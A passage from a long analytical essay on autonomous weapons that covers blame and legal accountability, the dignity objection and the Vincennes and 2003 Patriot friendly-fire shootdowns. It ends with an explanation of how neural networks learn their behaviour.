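Simpson and Müller also deny that every wrongful death needs someone to blame, and use a bridge as an example. If a bridge with a posted limit of five tons collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because people needed the money for other things than a stronger bridge. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

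For a weapon, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions for which the level was set. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, perhaps nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths.

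Civilians never agreed to bear this risk, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off with it if floods were more likely to drown them before it was built. The weapon would benefit the army's own soldiers more than enemy civilians, because the soldiers would escape the danger entirely while the civilians would only face less of it. Simpson and Müller accept this inequality when no alternative would share the benefits equally, since rejecting the weapon would leave the civilians at greater risk.

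A lower average risk can still leave some people worse off. Suppose human crews encounter 10,000 civilian vehicles, 100 of them ambulances, and wrongly attack 10, with every vehicle at equal risk. A machine wrongly attacks five, but four of those are ambulances. The average risk has halved, while the risk to each ambulance has risen from 0.1 percent to 4 percent. Simpson and Müller would have trouble accepting this weapon, because they hold that a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it. Regulators would therefore need error rates for different groups of civilians as well as an average.

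The risk to civilians also depends on the number of attacks. If the machine halves the risk per attack but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, civilians face one and a half times the original risk. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry that such weapons may make governments more willing to go to war.

They accept Sparrow's point that some deaths would be nobody's fault. But if the weapon reduced the risk to each person it endangered, it would be hard to tell those people that the army must use a more dangerous method so that there is always someone to blame.

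### What courts can do

International courts generally treat a violation as a war crime only if someone acted "willfully", as Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts*. This usually means that the person intended the unlawful result or was reckless, accepting that it might happen without being certain it would. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. An engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to massacre civilians can be guilty of a war crime, and so can a commander who recklessly sends a weapon into a city when it can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The general rule at the International Criminal Court (ICC) seems to require more than recklessness. Unless another rule applies, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knew only that the weapon might hit an ambulance could well escape conviction there.

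Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains why this doctrine fits machines badly. It requires a subordinate's crime, and a robot lacks the mental state needed to commit one. The commander must also have known, or had reason to know, what was going to happen. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "reason to know" as having information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It arguably should, because robots running the same software share its faults.

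Some lawyers want to close the gap by making negligent commanders, or the officials who procure the weapons, criminally liable. Crootof is wary of bringing negligence into criminal law. She would reserve punishment for people who act intentionally or recklessly and deal with accidents in another way.

A careless engineer is harder to hold liable than a careless commander. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the engineer may have finished the code years before the war. Victims could try suing for negligence instead, which does not require the guilty mind needed for a war crime, as Rethinking SLIC, a website on international law, points out. But according to Human Rights Watch, military contractors in the United States are immune if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it. They are also immune from civil claims over wartime acts.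 Cummings wants to abolish this protection. Even without it, victims in another country would need money and technical experts to prove that the weapon was defective. So an engineer could be liable in principle, but few victims would win such a case.

Governments are easier to hold responsible, at least in principle. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) applies the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so whatever they do with an autonomous weapon counts as the state's conduct.

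Violations are harder to attribute to a state when they are committed by an armed group it backs. The International Court of Justice requires proof that the state directed or enforced the violations, which is difficult to provide if the state only supplied software whose workings are opaque. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted a looser test of overall control, which a state can meet by, for example, helping to plan or coordinate the group's operations. Zigane thinks the looser test suits AI better.

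All states have an interest in the basic rules of international humanitarian law, so even a state that was not harmed can invoke a violator's responsibility. It can also take lawful measures such as suspending arms exports. Zigane finds that governments remain reluctant to do so because of their alliances and trade interests.

A state owes nothing under these rules unless it has breached an obligation, and a reasonable mistake may not be a breach. Crootof would borrow from accident law and make states strictly liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, so that they pay even if nobody was at fault. In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) would also have states pay for lawful acts that harm civilians. Strict liability gives an army a reason to consider how often it uses a weapon as well as how carefully.

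The United States has paid compensation without admitting fault. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people who died when one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation alone does not establish blame or recognise that someone wronged the victims. Governments may pay sooner if they don't have to admit fault, but a payment without that admission does not identify the responsible person Sparrow is looking for.

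### An ambulance after a software update

In a hypothetical case, an army uses drones that find and attack armoured vehicles. The contractor updates the software so that it also recognises camouflaged troop carriers. Two days later, a drone destroys an ambulance near the front and kills three people. The old software would not have targeted the ambulance. Who answers for the deaths depends largely on what the people involved knew beforehand.

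| Before the strike | Individuals | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers saw the update misidentify ambulances and hid it | Engineers to blame; prosecution possible if they accepted the risk of deaths; immunity from lawsuits in doubt | Responsible if the attack broke IHL |
| The commander read a warning about ambulances and sent the drone anyway | Commander to blame, probably for a war crime under the usual standard, but perhaps not at the ICC | Responsible |
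| Nobody tested the update on ambulances, though doing so was easy | Several people negligent; discipline possible, a war crimes conviction unlikely | Probably responsible for failing to take feasible precautions |
| Everyone tested it thoroughly, and nobody could reasonably have found the fault | Nobody to blame | May owe nothing now; would pay under Crootof's proposals |

If nobody tested the update on ambulances, several people did their jobs badly and are morally responsible for the killing, although no court is likely to convict them. If Himmelreich is right, the commander must still explain why the risk was worth taking even when everyone tested thoroughly. Simpson and Müller would add that a single strike does not show whether the weapon met its tolerance level. Judging that would take records from many missions with the new software.

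None of these situations involves a machine with aims of its own, so Sparrow's original argument does not cover them. Responsibility is hard to assign here because no one person has all the relevant knowledge. The engineers know how the software changed, the testers know what they left out, and the commander knows that ambulances use the road. Patrick Taylor Smith proposes a form of collective responsibility for such cases in a paper included in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023). An army could also require a named officer to approve each version of the software and agree to answer for its mistakes. It may seem unfair to hold that officer responsible for a fault nobody could have found, but less so if the officer accepted the role knowing this could happen.

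After a second strike, it would be much easier to find someone to blame, because once headquarters knows that the update caused the first one, sending another drone with the same software down the same road looks reckless. For a repeated fault, the gap in responsibility may last only until someone investigates. Dillon Patterson, in the Belfer Center's *Ethical Imperatives for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2020), argues that autonomous weapons can improve accountability because they typically record the data behind their decisions, and these records are far more accurate than soldiers' memories of a battle. But the army controls the records, and if it never looks at them, its commanders remain ignorant of the fault and are harder to prosecute.

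### Killing without understanding

The dignity objection would apply even if someone always answered for mistakes, because it also concerns strikes that kill the intended person. In his 2013 report to the UN, Christof Heyns argued that a human being should make the decision to use lethal force and, in doing so, confront the loss of each life. He wrote that machines have neither morality nor mortality, so they should not have the power of life and death over people.

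Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless someone who can understand the value of a life has considered the reasons for taking it. Software can check whether a set of conditions holds, but in his view this is not a judgement, and people have no right to hand that judgement to software. In an article on Asaro's work, the Future of Life Institute likens a weapon's "decision" to kill civilians to a computer's "decision" to freeze.

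Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument in 2015: nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so machines that follow rules cannot exercise it. This point has lost some force now that engineers train software on examples. Their other argument applies however engineers build the machine. They say that even if it always chose as a perfectly moral soldier would, it would not be acting for the right reasons, because it would not be acting for reasons at all. They compare it with a soldier who enlists out of racial hatred but kills only lawful targets. Something seems wrong with sending him to war, even though he never breaks a rule.

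If a soldier and a machine fire identical missiles at the same enemy fighter, on the same information, the result is the same, and the fighter probably never knows which one fired. One difference is that the soldier could have understood what was at stake and held back. If the objection rests on that chance of mercy, it depends partly on consequences, and armies could compare how often soldiers spare people they may lawfully kill with how often they kill people unlawfully. Otherwise, defenders of the objection have to explain why a killing is worse just because nobody understood it as it happened.

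Artillery makes this harder to explain, because gunners may fire at map coordinates without knowing anything about the individuals there, and few people think this alone makes artillery an affront to dignity. Asaro could reply that a person decided to attack this place at this time. But a commander who sends a drone against the tanks in one valley for an hour has made a similar decision, so this reply would count only against weapons that search a wide area or act for a long time without supervision.

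Sparrow sees landmines as disrespectful to human life because nobody decides anything about the person who steps on one. Most governments have banned anti-personnel mines, but the campaign against them relied mainly on the number of civilians they killed and maimed. The ban is therefore weak evidence that governments accept the dignity objection.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser should be as troubled by a soldier who kills with complete indifference as by a machine, because he isn't acting for the right reasons either. Yet armies seldom examine their soldiers' motives, and no court convicts a soldier merely for feeling nothing when he kills a lawful target. Asaro can exempt the indifferent soldier because he is able to understand what a life is, but then the victim's dignity depends on an ability the soldier never used.

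### Whether the dignity objection proves too much

Simpson and Müller think that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. Artillery may once have seemed an unworthy way to kill, but now it seems no more disrespectful than fighting face to face. They expect people to get used to robots in war as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. But people have also got used to plainly degrading practices, so familiarity alone doesn't show that a practice is respectful. In the collection by Lucas and colleagues, Richard Dean asks how far weapons developers should respect public attitudes, which are often hostile to these weapons.

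Sparrow later put more weight on respect, arguing in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect. Jenkins and Purves replied in a 2016 paper with the same main title that the supposed difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. They are two of the three philosophers who made the argument about right reasons, and they evidently think that argument doesn't depend on Sparrow's claim about respect.

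Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, opposes autonomous weapons. But in 2019 she concluded that dignity alone is a poor basis for opposing them, because people disagree about what it means and other weapons can violate it too. She prefers to combine dignity with arguments about compliance with the laws of war, human control and international stability.

Leonard Kahn, in the collection by Lucas and colleagues, wants restrictions instead of a ban. He notes that supporters of a ban have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that other weapons lack, and that always violates dignity. He proposes that an attack in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimises incidental harm to them. A machine would meet this standard if it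 behaved as a responsible combatant would, and Kahn leaves open whether any machine can. His standard is much easier to apply than Asaro's. However, it covers only behaviour, and Heyns and Asaro object even to a machine that behaves perfectly, so they could fairly say that he has answered a more practical question instead of theirs.

Refusing to use a machine can also be wrong. Filler (2026) draws on the idea of "dirty hands", the guilt that remains when someone does wrong to prevent something worse. A commander who rejects AI that could reasonably reduce civilian deaths may have dirty hands too. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can accept this, because they claim only that there is a moral reason against autonomous weapons and that stronger reasons can outweigh it. If soldiers would kill ten civilians and a machine would kill five, it is hard to see how dignity could justify the five extra deaths.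 But if the machine is cheaper and no safer, even a modest objection might rule it out.

### Attacks on people and attacks on objects

The responsibility objection applies whatever the weapon is meant to attack. The drone in the example was searching for armoured vehicles but killed three people in an ambulance.

The dignity objection does not apply when a machine destroys an incoming missile or an empty radar station, because nobody is the target. It clearly applies when the target profile is a human being. It is less clear whether it applies to a tank with a crew. If the wrong lies in being killed by something that can't understand what a life is, the crew suffer it as much as a soldier on foot would. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would then be too narrow, because a weapon aimed at tanks could still kill their crews.

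Supporters of such a ban can defend a line between people and objects by arguing that it matters what the weapon is aimed at. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be directed at them as a person. One might say that a weapon built to detect tanks is directed at the tank, and that the crew die because they are inside. A weapon built to detect human shapes reduces the people themselves to a pattern. That difference is real, but it may not matter much morally when the army knows that destroying the tank will kill everyone in it. The practical case for the line is stronger, because combatants are harder to recognise than tanks.

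## The argument that the danger lies in design, not machine intelligence

The hypothetical strike on the ambulance took only a faulty software update, not a machine with a will of its own. Many people who build or use weapons think most of the danger looks like this, and that fear of machine intelligence distracts from it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons have no aims of their own.
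2. The harm they do comes from choices people make about requirements, interfaces, data, testing and the preparation of users.
3. Engineers can control those choices.
4. So better design and training would reduce the danger more than limits on machine intelligence would.

The conclusion needs more support than the other three statements give it. Even if every past harm came from poor design, a limit on what machines may do could still be the quicker remedy. "Machine intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a machine wants something, or merely that it is good at a task, and a weapon that wants nothing can still be dangerously good at finding people. (Software that learns from examples also makes it harder to say that a weapon has no aims, or that engineers control what it does.)

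### Who has argued this

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, comes close to making this whole argument in her interview with Ford (2018) in *Architects of Intelligence*. "Even with weapons, there's a choice," she says, and whether there will be a disaster "depends on what choices we make". She means choices about what to build, how to test it and what to claim about it. She calls worries about robots running amok a distraction from the ethical problems of existing systems. Yet she also describes weapons as the one place where there is "extraordinary danger". For her, the key issue is what would happen if an enemy built AI weapons and her own country did not, which no design team can settle.

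Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British Army argued against a ban in 2018, in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*. She wrote that machines "have no moral agency" and cited the view that well-designed systems under effective human control can improve compliance with the laws of war. But she also concluded that the law already forbids leaving judgments of proportionality to an unpredictable machine, and she treated machines' lack of agency as a reason to restrict what they do.

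The emphasis on training has some official support. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged that "properly designed and tested" autonomous weapons can comply with IHL if a human commander or operator authorises their use. Coffey (2021), an Army officer, points out in *Ethics*, a paper for the US Naval War College, that the commission's 747-page report says little about what proper design and testing are. Coffey wants ethics education for everyone involved, from software designers to senior leaders with no technical role.

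The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, has assembled the most evidence for the claim that harm comes from design. He traces several military accidents to the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which contractors fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the software in sequence. The soldiers or sailors who will use it give feedback near the end. By then awkward interfaces are hard to change, some hazards that users would have noticed early may still be undiscovered, and others are known but too expensive to fix. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage, before anyone has written much code.

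### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a software-safety engineer at MIT, supplies much of the theory behind this view. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents involving software often happen while every part works as specified, because the specification was wrong. Accident investigators had traditionally looked for a broken part. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Unfolding the landing legs produced a brief, normal sensor signal. But the engineers who wrote the software took that signal to mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

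Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a piece of software, has to enforce a constraint such as "never fire at an airliner". To do that, it needs a means of acting, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate picture of the situation. Control can fail because the controller does not act when it should, acts when it should not, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon or carries on too long. Patriot batteries have failed in the first two ways, one by not firing at Dhahran in 1991 and others by firing when they should not have in 2003.

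Leveson's controllers include managers, procurement officials and regulators as well as crews and software, so her idea of design is much wider than engineering. If a general sends a weapon somewhere its designers never considered, she would count that as a failure of control, though an engineer could hardly have prevented it.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and can automate much of an engagement. The captain decided to fire, so the attack was not autonomous. The crew had misread a highly automated system, and the ship's surviving data tapes show how.

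The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The missile hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after radar first detected the plane. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with what the crew reported.

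| | Ship's recorded data at launch | Crew's report after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code that any aircraft may send | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The mistaken identification began with a badly designed control. Aircraft answer an electronic query with a code, and an operator selected the airliner on his console to read its code. But the device took its readings from a separate range window, which did not follow the selected aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left the window near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the crew in the ship's combat centre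 accepted this. One officer jumped up and told the captain it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a small readout on a console. As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer called out that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

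Nobody knows for certain why the petty officer thought so. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit the evidence to what they expect. Fogarty added that someone may have confused the aircraft's range, which was falling, with its altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he received an accurate report about the jet instead of the airliner.

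Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but his own timeline shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. At the time, that number was assigned to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported a speed of 445 knots for the airliner. The close match makes the Navy historians' account more plausible but does not prove it.

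Several changes might have prevented the attack. Fogarty recommended an altitude display on the large screens, a range window that follows the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some drones behave like airliners. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an indicator showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had asked for something similar in the 1970s. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it, and that the Navy would discuss the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

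The indicator might not have been enough. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report settled the matter, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered any warnings. The pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency.

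### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The US Army Research Laboratory found that friendly fire made up 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements, or two out of 11. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody died.

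The first victims were the crew of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

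The computer's criteria for such missiles covered models from all over the world, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, a fault that might not trigger a cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted identification code could have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

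The board listed eight contributing factors. Engineers had the most influence over two of them, the classification criteria and the Tornado's faulty equipment. The others concerned the rules for opening fire, training, communications, identification procedures, flight routes and written instructions. The case therefore supports the claim that harm comes from choices made before an attack much better than the claim that engineers control those choices.

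The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before it fired. About a week later, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. With the system still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 where the false track had placed a ballistic missile, and the Patriot hit the jet and killed its pilot.

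A clear warning that "ready" meant "fire" would probably have stopped this chain of events, as would an intermediate mode that tracked ballistic missiles automatically but waited for a person before launching. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. A Patriot defends crowded airspace that many friendly aircraft use.

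Hawley blames the Army at least as much as the engineers. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. After using that mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on it, while cutting training and putting less experienced people in the crews. Officers judged trainees by whether they could carry out "rote drills". According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skill needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

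Hawley had predicted such accidents in a 1992 paper, but system and training developers had not listened. In his view, an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic weapon, whatever the rules require of its operator. But he does not think longer courses would fully solve the problem. A general described a Patriot operator's job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. The Army improved its training after 2003, but Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and he was no longer sure what adequate training would be.

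### When investigators blame the crew

Official inquiries often blame people instead of design. Fogarty's inquiry into the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 found that Aegis had worked as designed, and Time reported the leaked findings under the headline *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. If the sailors had read the numbers on their displays correctly, they probably would not have shot down the airliner.

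Ding replies that military inquiries tend to stop too early, because their members are usually operators who may not want to implicate senior procurement officials. By his count, the 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. His criticism is only partly fair, since Fogarty did recommend changes to the displays.

The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain is a better example for Ding's argument. Ten sailors died when the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the ship's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. When the Navy surveyed its other ships, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It is reasonable to blame equipment that many crews struggle with.

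Almost any human error can be counted as evidence of bad design. If a sailor misreads a screen, one can blame the screen, and if he ignores a good screen, one can blame his training. A fairer test is whether other people in a similar position made the same mistake. The frigate USS Sides was near the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it was climbing and gave off no signals typical of a fighter. The comparison is imperfect because the Sides had different equipment and was not in a gun battle, but it suggests that calmer people could have read the situation correctly even with the technology of the time.

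### Whether good design can be enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow raises a more general objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argues that some systems will eventually fail however well people design and run them, because their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw (complexity) and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need fixed procedures and central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Adding safety devices may not help, because they are new parts that can interact with the old ones.

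The loss of the F/A-18 fits this description well. The radars interfered with one another, the launcher safeguard created a new way to fire by mistake, and the missile then homed in on a target nobody had aimed at. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because testers had already noticed that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, and nobody had corrected the fault. Hawley calls both shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, but he had seen them coming 11 years earlier, and failing to prevent a predicted accident is a different problem from having one that nobody could predict.

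Research on high-reliability organisations gives a more hopeful answer. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and others studied aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous, complicated work with few serious accidents. People there treat small errors as warnings and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. Hawley thinks weapon crews need the same habits, but he wrote in 2017 that Patriot units still lacked them, partly because the Army moves people to other jobs before they become expert.

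This research answers Perrow more than it supports the design argument, since it credits the organisations that operate a system and not the engineers who built it. It may also apply poorly to war. Ding notes that much of it concerns operations such as non-combat flying, where commanders could put safety ahead of other goals. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson and three colleagues criticised both theories and argued that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that there is usually time to correct a mistake. Weapon designers can sometimes do the same. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, although a battery facing a real anti-radiation missile might not survive the wait.

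There is less evidence that better design prevents accidents than that bad design causes them. Ding's main example is the 2021 airlift from Kabul, which the US Air Force planned with software from its own unit, Kessel Run. The unit's programmers worked closely with users throughout development. When the surge in flights overloaded the program, the programmers fixed it within 12 hours, and the military directed 2,627 flights during the mission. Ding admits that this was a single operation. The software also wasn't a weapon, and no enemy was trying to deceive it.

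After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot units decide to fire, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more during the invasion, so this limit on the weapon's freedom to act prevented further shootdowns immediately, whereas redesign and retraining would have taken years. It also took the Patriot "out of the fight", as Hawley puts it, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

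### Who makes the decisions

Even a good engineer who sees a design problem may lack the authority to fix it. Jaffe lost his argument about the altitude indicator. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding thinks such cases will recur as long as large contractors profit from the waterfall method and the officials who buy weapons are used to it.

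Commanders and governments then decide where to use the weapon. Fogarty found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean. The Vincennes was in a narrow gulf with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser there because it was the best protection against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. That may have been right, but it was a strategic judgement that no change to the software would have settled. Ding also places the ship inside Iranian waters at the time, although its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

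In an interview with Mind Matters (2022), the engineer Robert J. Marks divides responsibility between the engineer and the commander. "Design ethics" requires the engineer to make sure that a system does what the customer asked for and no more. "End user ethics" covers the commander's decision about whether to use it. The two jobs overlap in practice, because an engineer who leaves out a dangerous option or builds in a safer one changes what a commander can do under pressure. Patriot commanders, for example, put their launchers on standby because the designers had given them no mode between full automation and a much slower one.

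The claim that engineers can control these choices is too strong, unless "engineers" includes everyone who specifies, buys and operates a weapon. Coffey in effect accepts this by planning to educate seven kinds of worker, including military leaders. Grosz also allows that law and regulation could address problems that design cannot.

### Weapons that work exactly as designed

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who advised the House of Lords on testing, accepts the argument's first step but rejects its conclusion. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that there is "no evil intent, no self-awareness" in these weapons. He compares them to a chess program, which chooses moves its programmers never considered without intending anyone harm. But he thinks the campaign against the weapons made a strategic mistake by concentrating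 on accidents, because he worries most about weapons that have no defects.

His example is a small quadcopter that carries three grams of explosive and recognises people. It could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Because autonomous drones would need almost no pilots, a small group could kill on a scale that now takes an army. The software could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity. Unlike a nuclear attack, such an attack could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing any obvious threshold.

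Better engineering makes this problem worse. Russell says that a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough for many military purposes, and that an attacker who wants more certainty can send three. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Raising a single drone's success rate to 99 percent would improve the product by every ordinary measure, and it would give a killer about the same certainty with one drone instead of three. Such a weapon would also pass Marks's test of doing what the customer asked and no more.

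Russell presented these concerns to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, but this had little effect on the countries that opposed a treaty. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute made a short film, *Slaughterbots*. In it, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a tiny drone that finds and kills individuals, and unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Millions of people watched the film. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real, while the Russian ambassador in Geneva dismissed it as science fiction and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

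Scharre disputed the film's scenario in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that year. He argued that it depends on governments mass-producing tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody developing effective defences, and terrorists being able to obtain the drones and coordinate large attacks. Those doubts are reasonable, though there is now less doubt about numbers because both sides in the war in Ukraine build small attack drones in huge quantities. People still pick most of the targets there, and nobody has yet carried out an autonomous attack on anything like the scale he describes.

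Defenders of the design argument can answer that engineers could build in restrictions, such as software that refuses to target people. These would help against careless users and perhaps thieves, but not against a government that wanted a weapon for killing people, because that government would set the weapon's requirements.

A restriction on size would be harder to evade secretly. In 2019 Russell joined a small group of advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons who discussed a minimum weight and explosive charge. They modeled it on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The minimum would rule out tiny anti-personnel drones but leave armies free to develop autonomous tanks, submarines and aircraft. Such a rule would govern design, but governments would have to agree on it and enforce it. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing,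 but he expects manufacturers to push constantly against the limit, and he fears that accepting it would also mean accepting that larger machines may decide whom to kill.

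## What changes when behaviour is learned rather than programmed

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, investigators could examine the criteria the computer had used to classify the aircraft as a missile, because people had written those criteria down. They could not do the same with a neural network, because it learns its behaviour from examples. Learning therefore makes it harder to judge two premises of the design argument: that weapons have no aims of their own, and that engineers control the choices that lead to harm.

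### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as the pixels of a picture, into an output, such as the probability that the picture shows a tank. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and even a small image classifier can have millions of them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

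Engineers supply labelled examples and an objective, which is a formula for scoring the answers. A common objective gives each answer a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 50 percent, the penalty is 0.69. At 98 percent, it is only 0.02. After each batch of examples, a training program works out how the average penalty L would change if each weight w were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty:

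new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program may repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers choose the examples, the objective and the structure of the network, but nobody writes the rule the network follows. That rule is whatever the weights compute once the penalty is low. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know the rule.

Language models usually go through at least two stages of training. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, they attempt tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another model.

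### A classifier that learns the mud

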